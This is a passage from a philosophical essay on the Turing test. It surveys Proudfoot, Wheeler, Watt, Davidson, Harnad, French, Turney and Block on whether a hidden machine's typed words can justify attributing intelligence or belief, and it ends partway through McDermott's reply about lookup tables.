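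If she is right, hiding the machine cannot undermine the judge's justification. When an average judge finds a witness intelligent under the rules, there is no further fact about its intelligence that the judge could have missed, so revealing the machine afterwards could not prove the judgement wrong. Turing's colleague Max Newman said in the 1952 broadcast that, as he understood the test, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes". Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, reports that Turing agreed. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, says only that Turing did not object.

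Other readers of Turing disagree. Peter Millican thinks Turing called our judgements of intelligence emotional to warn us against prejudice. Bernardo Gonçalves objects that a criterion based on judges' reactions would encourage engineers to build machines that merely deceive. Proudfoot replies to Millican that Turing used a different phrase, "purely emotional", for objections that no argument could overcome. She replies to Gonçalves that specifying who judges, and under what conditions, excludes individual bias, and that nobody has shown that a machine built only to deceive would do well.

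The comparison to colour has a more awkward problem. When you hold a curtain up to the window, you report whether it looks red, but Turing's judge reports only which witness is the human. The judge might pick X because its answers are careless and rude, without finding it at all intelligent. Wheeler avoids this problem by defining "appears intelligent" in the game as succeeding in deceiving the judge. That definition makes the criterion usable, but it also makes it less plausible that appearing intelligent is enough for being intelligent.

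### Red curtains and fool's gold

Wheeler agrees with Proudfoot that Turing treated intelligence as response-dependent, but thinks she attributes the wrong kind of response-dependence to him. On her reading, Wheeler says, Turing holds a transparency model, on which having a property is just producing the right response in the right people under the right conditions. This model fits red fairly well. Wheeler instead attributes to Turing a reference-fixing model, on which our responses only pick something out, and its underlying nature determines what else is of the same kind. For example, people first picked out water by its being wet, colourless and tasteless, but a substance is water because it is H<sub>2</sub>O.

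Fool's gold shows how gold differs from red. Suppose a prospector brings home a shiny yellow lump and everyone in town takes it for gold. If gold were like red, their judgment would make it gold. But when an assayer tests the lump and finds iron and sulphur, everyone agrees that it was never gold.

Suppose that witness X convinces an average judge, and that an engineer then opens the cabinet and finds none of the processing that intelligence consists in. On the transparency model, X is intelligent anyway. On the reference-fixing model, the judge counted X as intelligent provisionally, presuming it had the right inner workings, and should now withdraw the attribution. The inner workings Wheeler has in mind are a computational organisation that people, machines and Martians could all share, so X wouldn't need a brain.

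One of Wheeler's arguments concerns the experts whom Turing kept off the jury. An expert may refuse to call a program intelligent because she understands it, and Wheeler thinks Turing would have considered her mistaken. Under the transparency model, the only explanation for her mistake is that she is the wrong sort of judge, which amounts to saying that she is wrong because she disagrees with a novice. The reference-fixing model provides a better explanation, which is that the machine has the right organisation and she has failed to recognise it.

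Wheeler also thinks the transparency model may be circular. We can explain red through sensations of red, which are not themselves red, but judging that something is intelligent itself uses intelligence. He doesn't claim that this circularity is fatal to the model.

The historical dispute depends on a few sentences, and one of them fits Wheeler's reading badly. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said that one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". Under that definition, thinking would have no underlying nature for an engineer to find, though Turing did not say that he accepted the definition.

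Wheeler's version is the more useful of the two for the dispute about hiding the machine. It keeps the screen as a fair way to reach a first verdict but allows that a look inside could overturn it. Its weakness is that nobody yet knows how to test for intelligence by looking inside. Wheeler leaves open which computational organisation intelligence would be, and until somebody finds out, an engineer who opens the machine won't know what to look for.

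### Watt on what the screen does to the judge

Proudfoot and Wheeler both rely on an average judge but say little about what goes on in the judge's mind. Watt (1996), in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, argues that the whole test depends on how the judge thinks. He uses "naive psychology" to mean folk psychology, which he regards as an evolved faculty. This faculty inclines us to see minds in some things more readily than in others, so the result of a test depends on the judge as well as the witness.

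In his thesis, Watt doubts that a screen can separate a witness's mind from its body in the way Turing wanted. Among animals, including people, a particular form goes with a particular kind of behaviour, and both stay fairly constant, so a quick check for resemblance to oneself works as a guide to minds. Machines can vary in both form and behaviour. Watt thinks we need more evidence before assuming that the two can be separated. He also rejects Harnad's claim that biology plays no part in our judgement of a pen-pal, because he thinks knowing that the pen-pal is human matters to that judgement.

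He adds that the screen is itself an appearance that biases the judge, because people expect to find a dumb machine at the other end of a terminal. His best evidence is a story from Douglas Hofstadter. Some students staged a reversed Turing test in which a person played a program. In a trial run, the student at the keyboard behaved as himself, and none of the observers seemed to suspect that they were talking to a human. Their teacher concluded that the class would regard anything on a video terminal as mechanically produced, however insightful or poetic.

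Watt compares this with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1967), in which people made the opposite error. Students put yes-or-no questions to what they believed was a counsellor and found sensible advice in the answers, even though the answers were random and sometimes contradicted each other. Hofstadter's observers had a much richer conversation to judge from, yet they saw a program. In both cases, people seem to have been guided mainly by what they already believed was at the other end. The Hofstadter story is only an anecdote, but together the two cases suggest that a judge who can't see the witness relies on an assumption about it rather than becoming neutral.

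Those who favor hiding the machine can reasonably reply that both of Turing's witnesses type through the same terminal, so any suspicion of terminals handicaps the human as much as the machine. This keeps the comparison between them fair, but it doesn't show how much understanding the judge attributes to either, since both might seem rather mechanical.

Watt's point about form and behaviour may even support the screen. If resemblance is a good guide among animals because their form and behaviour go together, it is a poor guide to machines, because a designer can put a friendly face on a very simple program. Watt shows that seeing the machine would influence the judge, but blind auditions exist to prevent that kind of influence. He would need a further argument to show that the machine's form is evidence about its mind. He also says that nobody had studied whether people's first reactions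 to a form survive a long conversation.

### Putting the machine in the judge's chair

If the test depends so heavily on the judge's folk psychology, one could test a machine by making it the judge, as in Watt's inverted test. The machine questions two hidden witnesses and should succeed and fail where a human judge would. It should be unable to identify either witness as a machine when both are human or when one is a machine of its own class, but it should catch any cruder machine that a human judge would catch. Watt excludes shortcuts, such as letting the machine recognise an exact copy of itself.

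He foresaw the objection that a program might fake this. He conceded that a program could easily fake an inability to tell witnesses apart, but he thought that matching a human's ability to tell them apart would take all the background knowledge needed to pass the ordinary test.

Robert French replied that a very simple program with no intelligence could pass. It could put a fixed list of subcognitive questions to each witness, compare the replies with stored answers from a large number of people, and declare the worse match to be the machine. It would not need to understand stubbed toes, because the stored answers came from people who did. Websites already use automatic puzzles called CAPTCHAs to tell people from programs, and hardly anyone would call a CAPTCHA intelligent, even if it never made a mistake.

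French's reply is convincing against the inverted test as a proof of intelligence. It is less damaging to a more modest use that Watt also had in mind, studying how a system attributes mental states to others. Researchers have since run inverted tests with language models as judges. The judging machine still receives only typed words, however, so the inverted test does not resolve Watt's own doubt about separating form from behaviour.

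### Judging in both directions

In a reciprocal Turing test, proposed in 2020, every participant judges every other. The argument for it starts from Turing's assumption that the judge is intelligent and, in particular, can tell a thinker from a mere machine. The ordinary test doesn't check whether the machine can do this too. The inverted test checks only this, so a perfect CAPTCHA could pass it. According to the proposal, human-like intelligence involves recognising others as intelligent and being recognised by them, much as friendship requires two people to regard each other as friends.

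Recognition of this kind should be symmetric, so that if Ann recognises Ben as a thinker, Ben recognises Ann. It should also be transitive, so that if Ann recognises Ben and Ben recognises Carol, Ann recognises Carol. The proposal illustrates transitivity with a cat whose owner thinks less of it because it seems to regard a robot vacuum cleaner as intelligent.

In the suggested format, people and machines hold private conversations in pairs, for two rounds of five minutes each, and may gossip about the others. With *n* participants this takes 5*n*(*n* − 1) minutes if one pair talks at a time, so six participants need two and a half hours. Each participant waits until the end to say which of the others were people and which were machines. The organisers then draw a graph of who recognised whom and look for places where symmetry or transitivity fails.

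The graph would show more than a count of misidentifications, but it would be hard to interpret. A link may be missing because a participant wrongly withholds recognition. According to the proposal, people whom others accepted as intelligent have wrongly denied the intelligence of whole groups of human beings. Participants who agree could also be mistaken.

Participants in this format don't need to see each other. Recognition has to be mutual, and typed messages can go in both directions. If the problem with Turing's test is that only one side judges, we can fix it without revealing the person or the machine.

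Identity is harder to leave hidden. Suppose that Ann and a machine talk, and each concludes that the other is human. The links in the graph run both ways, but Ann has recognised a human being who doesn't exist. Even according to the proposal, people commonly retract their judgement when they learn that they were talking to a machine, and recognition that would end once one party learnt what the other was is a poor model of mutual recognition.

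One remedy, an option mentioned in the proposal itself, would be to ask participants whether the others are intelligent instead of whether they are human. The organisers could then reveal which participants were machines and ask everyone to judge again. The first round would keep the advantages of a blind audition, and the second would show whether Ann still judges her partner intelligent once she knows it is a machine.

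## Whether words alone are enough evidence

Suppose witness X types that its dog hates the postman. The judge understands the sentence and might conclude that X has beliefs about dogs. In his 1990 essay "Turing's Test", collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that this conclusion is unwarranted, because the judge can't tell from the text what, if anything, connects X's word "dog" with dogs.

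### What the word "dog" is about

Davidson concedes a good deal to Turing. If he found out that his best friend had hatched from an egg, or consisted of silicon, he would change his mind about what a person can be made of but still believe his friend could think. He objects that Turing hides too much outward behaviour. Many critics object to considering only outward behaviour, but Davidson does not.

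Davidson also simplifies the test by removing the human witness, because something could think and still be easy to distinguish from a person. The judge questions one hidden object and decides whether it thinks.

Ordinarily we can tell that someone thinks without knowing any of their thoughts. You see a woman at a bus stop, or somebody tells you that she is there, and you need no further proof that she thinks. The text channel rules out this shortcut, so the judge has only the typed answers. Those answers are evidence of thought only if the respondent means something by them, and Davidson holds that the judge can't establish that it means something without establishing what it means.

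The answers are grammatical, fit the questions, and display knowledge of the world. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that thought must lie behind it, but the thought may not be X's. A programmer who knows about dogs could have linked the word "dog" to "bark", "lead" and "postman", and given X only those links between words. The sentence about the postman would then have a meaning, which the programmer supplied, but X would mean nothing by it.

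With people, we have two kinds of evidence besides their words. We can see that the speaker is a person and infer that she learnt her language as people do, among the things it describes. Or, if we don't know her language and have no translator, we can watch what prompts her to speak. If she says the same strange word each time a dog runs past, we can make a first guess at its meaning. Turing's judge can do neither, so Davidson wants to bring the object into the open, where the judge can see how its answers depend on things they can both observe.

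Davidson called this three-way arrangement of two speakers and a shared world triangulation. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* quotes Davidson's description of two or more creatures responding to the same distant stimuli "and to one another's responses". According to *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, one use of the idea is to settle which link in a chain of causes someone is thinking about. When X says "dog", the causes include the dog, the light travelling from it, and the signal in X's camera. Different light reaches the judge's eyes, but the same dog started both chains, so it is the natural candidate for what X is talking about.

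Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* replies that triangulation gives minimal help with the problem it is meant to solve. X and the judge both see the dog, but the lamp that lit it and the owner who let it out also helped cause what they saw. Something besides triangulation has to rule out these other causes, perhaps the judge's own sense of what is worth remarking on. This is a serious difficulty if triangulation is meant to explain how words get their meanings. It matters less to Davidson's advice to the judge, who will learn more about X's use of "dog" by watching X with a dog than by reading what X types.

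### Whether X lacks a meaning or the judge lacks evidence

So far the argument is about evidence. X may mean dog by "dog", but the judge can't know. Davidson then makes a stronger claim, that "thought and meaning require a history of a particular sort". He imagines a person who has never met or heard of a dog but has often met cogs, a different animal that looks exactly the same. This person points at a dog and says "That's a dog". According to Davidson, the person is mistaken, because their word "dog" applies to cogs. A computer with a camera may be programmed to say "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. If it has never had any experience of dogs, Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything.

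The next essay in the collection gives a more extreme example. Lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate seems to recognise his friends and answers them in what sounds like English, but Davidson says it has no thoughts, because it has no past. Nothing about the duplicate is hidden, yet his friends could watch it all day and have it scanned without finding anything missing.

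On Davidson's view, watching an artefact now is not enough. We can infer a great deal about a person's past from watching them briefly, because nearly all people learn to talk about dogs in much the same way. We can't make that inference about an artefact, so someone has to tell us its history, or we have to watch it long enough to see some of that history happen. Of the five hidden things, Davidson wants the judge to know about bodily conduct and origin, but by origin he means how the witness came to behave as it does, and he doesn't care how it was born or built.

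But the judge could learn both without seeing the witness. Davidson says that the judge must be able to "see or otherwise learn" what the witness responds to, and he lets someone assure the judge that no person is secretly typing the witness's answers. A reliable informant could also tell the judge, in typed words, that the witness has spent six years among dogs with a working camera and that people corrected it when it called a fox a dog. His argument counts more against keeping the judge ignorant of the witness than against typed conversation. It also explains why a pen-pal's letters are enough for us to attribute thoughts to her, since we already know roughly how she learnt her words.

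The claim about history is harder to accept. Davidson says that understanding the mind of an artefact simply takes longer, which suggests that the swamp duplicate would come to mean dog by "dog" after a year or so of walking them. Yet it would talk and act the same way at the start of the year as at the end. Davidson compares thinking about dogs with remembering the American Civil War, which nobody born long after it can do, however much they have heard about it. But people can think about the war without remembering it.

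### Thinking without the right connections

Kuczynski accepts that some thoughts require a causal connection to their objects, but not that thinking in general does. He imagines Robo-John, an artificial double who behaves exactly like a man called John. To exclude any influence from a designer, he supposes that a sandstorm put Robo-John together. When Robo-John says "Plato was wise", nothing connects him with Plato, so he isn't referring to Plato. Davidson would conclude that Robo-John doesn't think at all. Kuczynski thinks this confuses the true claim that concepts sometimes involve causal connections with the false claim that they consist of them.

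His main examples are dreamers and brains in vats. Someone who dreams of a pink elephant isn't thinking about an actual elephant, but is still thinking that a four-legged creature is moving about. This thought is existential, meaning that it is about there being something of a certain kind and not about any particular thing. A brain in a vat could have such thoughts too. If you discovered that you had always been a brain in a vat, you would have to admit that your idea of Plato wasn't an idea of anyone. But you would still know what a leg is, because you would know what legs do, and you would be no worse at mathematics than anyone else.

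These cases are effective against Davidson's claim about history. They help Turing's judge less, because we already assume that a sleeping person or a human brain can think, and we can't assume this of witness X. Kuczynski shows that lacking the right history need not prevent X from thinking, but this gives the judge no positive reason to believe that X does think. Kuczynski explicitly leaves that question open.

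His distinction suggests that a text channel undermines some attributions more than others. Suppose X finds the mistake in a proof about prime numbers and explains how to repair it. The judge would gain little by standing next to X, because prime numbers are not physical objects that X could look at or point to. So the judge has better grounds for saying X understands the proof than for saying X believes there is a dog on the lawn.

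Davidson would probably object that nothing can understand just one subject. He says a computer can tell you that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but it doesn't know this unless it also knows what a flight is and that Tuesday is a day of the week. It can't have one belief without having many others. But a typed conversation is a good way to find out whether a witness has this breadth. The judge can ask what a flight is, which day follows Tuesday, and whether a passenger who arrives at nine will catch the plane.

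### The Total Turing Test

Harnad has a different reason for wanting to bring the machine into the open. He wants to know how to build something with a mind, and he thinks a test of typed conversation leaves out most of what people can do. To pass his Total Turing Test, a candidate must do everything that real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that nobody can tell apart from theirs. For example, it must be able to fetch a red ball as well as discuss one. French takes this to mean that a machine that didn't look human would fail immediately, but Harnad says that looks are no good reason to deny something a mind. He also thinks looks matter less than they did in Turing's day, now that film audiences have grown fond of metal robots.

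One of his arguments comes from scientific method. A physicist who had to explain only some motions of some objects could invent any number of laws that fit, and nearly all would be wrong. Similarly, many programs might imitate one human ability by methods unlike ours. Each further ability that a single machine has to match rules out some of the wrong methods.

Harnad's other main argument is what he calls the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language would look up one word, find several others they didn't know, look those up, and eventually come back to the first. To escape the circle, they would need to connect some of the words with things other than through definitions. Harnad proposes that a machine's basic words should name categories it can pick out with its own sensors, and that it can build the rest from these.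 A machine that could recognise dogs and houses, for example, could learn "kennel" from a definition.

Harnad also suspects that a machine would need the abilities of a robot to pass even the typed test, though it might never have to display them. He finds it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about the objects in the world "till doomsday" without having encountered any of them. He adds that many species can move about and handle things without having language, but he knows of none that has language without these other abilities.

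### Scratching at the door

Harnad describes his test as a more rigorous version of the one we already apply to one another. In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, the philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) replies that it demands much more than that. He argues that in everyday life we use partial tests, which look for the particular abilities that go with a particular mental state. We say that Fido wants to go out because he is scratching at the door, without first checking whether he can do long division. Hauser quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who observed that we don't deny that someone can love because they can't do differential calculus.

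If passing the Total Turing Test were required for having a mind, the test would exclude every animal except human beings. It might also exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. Harnad replies that it makes sense to model the normal case first and deal with exceptions later. Hauser doubts that there is a normal case. Many blind people hear better than most sighted people, everyone has a poor sense of smell compared with a dog, and no single person can do most of the things that people can do.

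Harnad could avoid this by saying that passing his test is enough for having a mind but not necessary. The test would then give him no reason to deny that a machine without a body has a mind if it passes Turing's version. If he counts the missing conduct as evidence against the machine having a mind, he has to explain why it isn't also evidence against a paralysed person having one.

Hauser then argues that, whether or not the prediction about chatting till doomsday is right, the judge doesn't need the Total Turing Test to find out about a machine's command of language. If a machine needs the abilities of a robot to converse like a person, then passing Turing's typed test already shows that it has them. If it can converse like a person without those abilities, then testing for them isn't a reliable way to test its command of language.

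Hauser suggests that Harnad could reply that a machine without robotic abilities might produce all the right sentences but wouldn't understand them. Hauser notes that this reply depends on accepting the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing the language.

We do use partial tests to attribute mental states to dogs and children, but this doesn't particularly favour typed conversation. Fido's scratching is bodily behaviour, which a text channel would hide, so typing is a poor way to test whether a candidate wants to go out. Turing's oral examination is, however, a good partial test of whether a candidate understands a sonnet. What the judge can learn by typing therefore depends on which mental state is in question.

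### Flugly and the search engine

French's subcognitive questions would let the judge test, through text alone, whether the respondent has lived in a body. In *Peeking behind the screen*, he suggests asking how good the name "Flugly" would be for a glamorous Hollywood actress, on a scale of one to ten. Nobody could look up the answer. Most people would call it a dreadful name for an actress but quite suitable for a teddy bear, because it reminds them of "fluffy" and "cuddly".

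The judge compares both witnesses' answers with those of a large sample of people, as French's program for the inverted test does, and decides that the witness whose answers match less well is the machine. French expects this method to expose every machine that hasn't lived a human life. He expects it to fail a perfectly intelligent person born with eyes on his knees as well, because that person would have unusual views on long trousers and falling off bicycles. He therefore sees no point in Harnad's harder test. He compares proposing it to the decision of a committee that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock, then raises the weight to 25 tonnes because it worries that somebody might lift the rock by a trick.

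In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, the computer scientist Peter Turney (2001) agreed that the test is too hard but thought that a computer without a body could answer these questions. He used word counts from about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a name for an actress, he took the pages containing both "actress" and "glamorous" and calculated the share in which a word beginning with "Flu" appeared within ten words of "actress". He did the same for an accountant in a film and for a teddy bear. He then converted the three shares to French's scale, setting the lowest at one and the highest at ten.

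| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages searched | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 12,216 | 1 | 1 |
| An accountant in a film | 21,682 | 4 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 508,833 | 421 | 10 |

The order agrees with French's own intuitions. Turney also got sensible ratings for objects as musical instruments: ten for coconut shells, four for radios and one for banana peels. He allowed himself only one attempt at each question so that he couldn't adjust the method to get answers he liked.

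The results are less impressive in detail. Turney's scale guaranteed that one of the three uses of the name would score one and another would score ten, whatever the counts were. The actress's rating was based on a single page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. Turney also chose the search terms himself and relied on an informal survey to show that the answers were humanlike. As he says, though, he was only trying to show that such answers are possible without a body.

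French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tested the program on new questions, asking it and 26 American undergraduates to rate lawyers as various things. The students thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program gave "lawyers as slimeballs" 1.06 out of ten, slightly less than "lawyers as kangaroos". It also rated John the best of 20 names for both a father and a mother. Pages that mention fathers usually mention mothers too, and the program had no information about either except which words appeared near them.

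They add that a clever judge would try her questions on the program beforehand and keep only those it got wrong. This works if she can obtain the program in advance, but less well against a machine she hasn't tested. It also makes French's claim hard to refute, since a single question that the program still gets wrong is always enough to defend it.

A decade later, in *Moving beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) conceded that huge collections of recordings and text might let a computer answer many questions about people's feelings and reactions. He still expected no machine to pass the test in the foreseeable future, because there would always be questions about the oddities of the human body. In one, the witness puts both palms together, folds down the middle fingers until their knuckles touch, and tries to part the other pairs of fingers one at a time. The ring fingers won't separate.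 A person can discover this by trying it, but French had already published the question and its answer more than once, so a machine trained on text could have learned the answer from his publications.

### Machines that learnt from text

Current language models can pass the Turing test, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and they have not lived human lives. French's prediction was therefore wrong about the test as people run it. But he specified a rigorous test, in which the judge has a list of subcognitive questions and a survey of human answers. Passing against judges without such a list doesn't show whether a machine would pass his test.

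*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what French had in mind. It compares how people and language models represent about 4,442 words. The models matched people best on features unrelated to the senses or movement. They did less well on sensory features and worst on those involving movement, according to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work. GPT-4 and Gemini, which learnt from images as well as text, were closer to people than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which learnt from text alone. Images may not explain the whole difference, since GPT-4 was also generally more capable than GPT-3.5. Newer models have long since replaced all four.

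This is partly what French would expect. Writing conveys a lot about how people see the world but least about what they do with their bodies, which is what he told the judge to ask about. However, a difference that shows up across thousands of ratings might be too small for a judge to notice in conversation.

Harnad's prediction has held up less well, because models trained only on text do converse coherently about objects they have never encountered. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) says that nobody can honestly claim not to be surprised by what ChatGPT can do. He attributes its success partly to what he calls biases in language itself, which appear when a model learns from text on this scale. He still denies that it understands, because it lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding to connect its words with what they refer to. Hauser foresaw this escape from the dilemma, which is to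 accept that the machine converses but deny that it understands.

Language models have refuted Harnad's prediction, but they strengthen his complaint about the text channel. If only a machine that had interacted with dogs could talk sensibly about them, then sensible talk about dogs would be good evidence of that interaction, and the judge could infer it without seeing the machine. Now that a machine can learn to talk this way from text alone, the judge can't make that inference. Anyone who thinks understanding requires interacting with objects therefore has more reason than before to want to see the machine do so.

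### Whether a model's words refer

Whether anyone can learn meaning from the form of language alone is still in dispute. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that nobody could. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people, learns to predict their messages, and eventually impersonates one of them. They say it will never grasp what the messages mean, however good its predictions become. The octopus is in much the same position as a witness in Turing's test, except that the person at the other end of the cable doesn't suspect anything.

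*Understanding AI* (2024) takes the opposite view. It argues that large bodies of text mirror the world to some extent, so a model that learns their patterns is learning about more than words and already understands language in an elementary way. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) makes the narrower claim that the internal states of a model trained only on text could be connected with the world in the way that reference requires. It takes no position on whether such a model understands anything. It also warns that a model trained on images as well might lack this connection unless it meets further conditions. If so, giving the witness a camera wouldn't automatically ground its words. Davidson thought the same about the computer that says "That's a dog".

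Whether words alone are enough evidence depends largely on how far reference can be passed from one speaker to another. Nobody alive has met Plato, but we can refer to him because people who knew him used his name and others passed it down to us. A language model's word "dog" also comes from people who knew dogs. Harnad's dictionary example suggests a limit to this, since we can learn "Plato" from books only because we learnt words such as "man" and "teacher" by meeting men and teachers. The model has learnt all its words the way we learnt "Plato". Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker can refer to things if it learnt every word this way.

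Even if such a speaker's words can refer to dogs, it might have no beliefs about them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates the objection that a model's words don't refer from the objection that a model can't communicate anything with its sentences unless it intends to. A parrot that has learned "the dog is out" from its owner produces a sentence about a dog, and the owner might sensibly check the gate without supposing that the parrot was trying to warn anyone. Similarly, the judge may be right that X's sentence is about a dog and a postman, and still have to find out whether X believes it.

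## Whether seeing the mechanism would cancel the attribution

After a long, sensible conversation with witness X about dogs, the judge concludes that X believes dogs dislike postmen. An engineer then opens the cabinet and explains how X produced its replies. The judge should plainly withdraw the attribution if the engineer finds a recording of somebody else's conversation. It is less clear what the judge has learnt if the engineer finds circuits doing arithmetic, since that is what everyone expects to find in a computer.

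### Two explanations of the same behaviour

James Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the Turing test*, treated the conversation as evidence about what goes on inside the machine. In a passage that Proudfoot quotes, he says he believes another person thinks because thinking is part of the theory he uses to explain what that person does, and he saw no reason why he couldn't learn about a computer's thinking in the same way. Moor still held this view in *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001), where he defended the test as inductive and denied that it defines thinking. Further evidence can overturn an inductive conclusion, so a judge who reasons like Moor must consider what the engineer finds.

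Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that this reasoning counts against the machine. If we attribute thoughts to something because they best explain its behaviour, we have no reason to attribute them to a computer. Stalker argued that a computer's physical structure, program and surroundings best explain its behaviour, and that explanation does not include thoughts.

Stalker is right only if mechanical and mental explanations compete. Suppose a neuroscientist traced everything in your friend's nervous system between her glance at a black sky and her reaching for her coat. You would have a complete mechanical explanation of her arm's movement, but you would hardly conclude that she had no belief about the rain. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison against people who dismiss language models as mere matrix multiplication. Anyone who thinks a mechanical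 explanation rules out mental states in a machine must either accept that it rules them out in people too or explain why the two cases differ.

Some philosophers do worry about the human case. If nerve signals are enough to move your friend's arm, her belief seems to play no part in causing the movement. Jerry Fodor, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote, wrote that if his wanting something were not literally responsible for his reaching for it, "it's the end of the world". Whatever the answer, this puzzle gives no reason to accept your friend's beliefs but deny the machine's.

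Moor argued that a mechanical explanation need not exclude a mental one. He later discussed a checkers program that scored each position by adding up features of the board, weighted by importance. It adjusted the weights by playing many games, and eventually beat a champion. Moor argued that a program using this formula could still be making decisions, since a human player could decide in the same way.

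A mental explanation can also remain useful to people who can read the program. Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, takes the intentional stance towards the chess computer Deep Blue, though he calls its beliefs and desires "skeletal versions" of the human kind. Its designers could in principle have calculated each move from the code, but only by doing the computer's work by hand. It is much quicker to ask what a player who wanted to win would do.

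Turing noted in 1948 that people may lose the inclination to attribute thoughts to a machine once they see how it works. In 1952 he said the same of brains, where visible cause and effect would look like "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". Losing this inclination is therefore a poor guide to whether the thoughts are there. Stalker's argument requires a mechanism from which the judge would learn more than the fact that the witness has a mechanism.

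### A machine with every reply in store

The philosopher Ned Block described such a mechanism in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite, because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and nobody can type more than a certain amount in that time. Block imagined programmers listing every conversation in which the second party always makes sense. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth.

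In a tidier version, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening message, then one reply to each thing the judge might say next, and so on, forming a branching tree. They keep the replies consistent by imagining a particular person. Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, chooses an aunt whose strange nephew has brought her to the teletype. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she tells the judge to ask her nephew, who is the professor. If the judge types "xyxyxyxy", she says that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

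This machine would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

Finding the table would defeat the attribution because the table explains the evidence the judge relied on. Block compares the machine with a man called Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves on the other's board. Spectators who discover his method still think the moves are brilliant, but they realise that somebody else thought of them.

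Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without working as we do. He imagines that we meet Martians, enjoy their films, contribute to their journals, and then discover that their minds process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent. His argument requires only that some kinds of processing be too poor to count as intelligent, and he admits that he can't say exactly what richness the table lacks. He also isn't sure what he would say if human beings turned out to use such a table. He says he might then have to call the machine intelligent, but only in the way that an atheist would have to admit that God existed if the atheist turned out to be God.

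Block's subject is intelligence, but his example also shows what the machine lacks for us to attribute a belief to it. The aunt mentions her professor nephew in thousands of branches of the tree, and nothing in the machine connects these mentions. If a programmer changed one reply to make the nephew a dentist, he would still be a professor everywhere else. When a person learns that her nephew has changed jobs, that single change of belief alters what she says about his salary, his hours and whom to ask about relativity.

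### How large the table would be

If each character is one of 30 symbols (the 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30<sup>300</sup> possible texts of 300 characters, which is only a few sentences. That is about 10<sup>443</sup> texts, since the base-ten logarithm of 30 is about 1.477, and 300 times this is about 443.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott counted the messages that a judge could send in a single turn. Most of them are gibberish, but the judge is free to type gibberish, and leaving it out reduces the count less than one might expect. Block estimated that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and that a judge and a witness might exchange a hundred of them in an hour.

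| What is counted | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Texts of 300 characters from 30 symbols | 10<sup>443</sup> |
| One message of 500 characters from 95 symbols (McDermott) | 7 × 10<sup>988</sup> |
| One message of up to 85 words, mostly from the 10,000 commonest (McDermott) | 3 × 10<sup>367</sup> |
| Conversations of 100 meaningful sentences (Block) | 10<sup>1500</sup> |
| Cubes one Planck length across that would fill the observable universe (McDermott) | 2 × 10<sup>185</sup> |

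The Planck length is far smaller than anything physicists can measure. Even if every cube of space one Planck length wide held one of the possible 300-character texts, the universe would have room for only about one in 10<sup>258</sup> of them. The complete table for an hour-long conversation of fifty exchanges would have more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> entries.

Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. If being intelligent simply meant being able to pass the test, an unintelligent machine that passes would be as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with different physics. This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence by the test, but Moor does not, and his judge has to deal only with machines that somebody could build. Proudfoot reports that Turing's remarks in 1952 suggest a similar reply, that nobody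 could store such a table and that a machine using one would take years to answer.

The judge can therefore learn something about the mechanism from the arithmetic, without opening the cabinet. If a machine fits in a building and replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, it isn't looking up whole conversations in a list, though it might still be using simpler tricks. ELIZA worked largely by ranking key words, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" produced a question about the user's father. At the first Loebner competition, five of the ten judges took a descendant of ELIZA for a human.

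Knowing how such a program works helps a judge choose what to ask, even before anyone decides what to conclude from the mechanism. ELIZA's descendants swapped "you" and "me" mechanically. When one judge typed "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?", the winning program answered with a garbled sentence that ended in "for you aren't you?". A judge who knew about the swapping could have exposed the program through the text channel in one turn.

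### Whether the table might have a mind after all

McDermott accepts that the table is impossibly large but denies that we can dismiss it as mindless. He first asks where it would come from. He imagines an actor at the other end of the wire who answers as Block's aunt, so the judge is obviously talking to a person. He then replaces the actor with 10<sup>367</sup> actors, each of whom prepares the aunt's reply to a different message that the judge might send next. Only one reply is used, but the judge is still talking to an actor, after a short delay. The actors could work two turns ahead, then three, until they have recorded every reply before the conversation begins.

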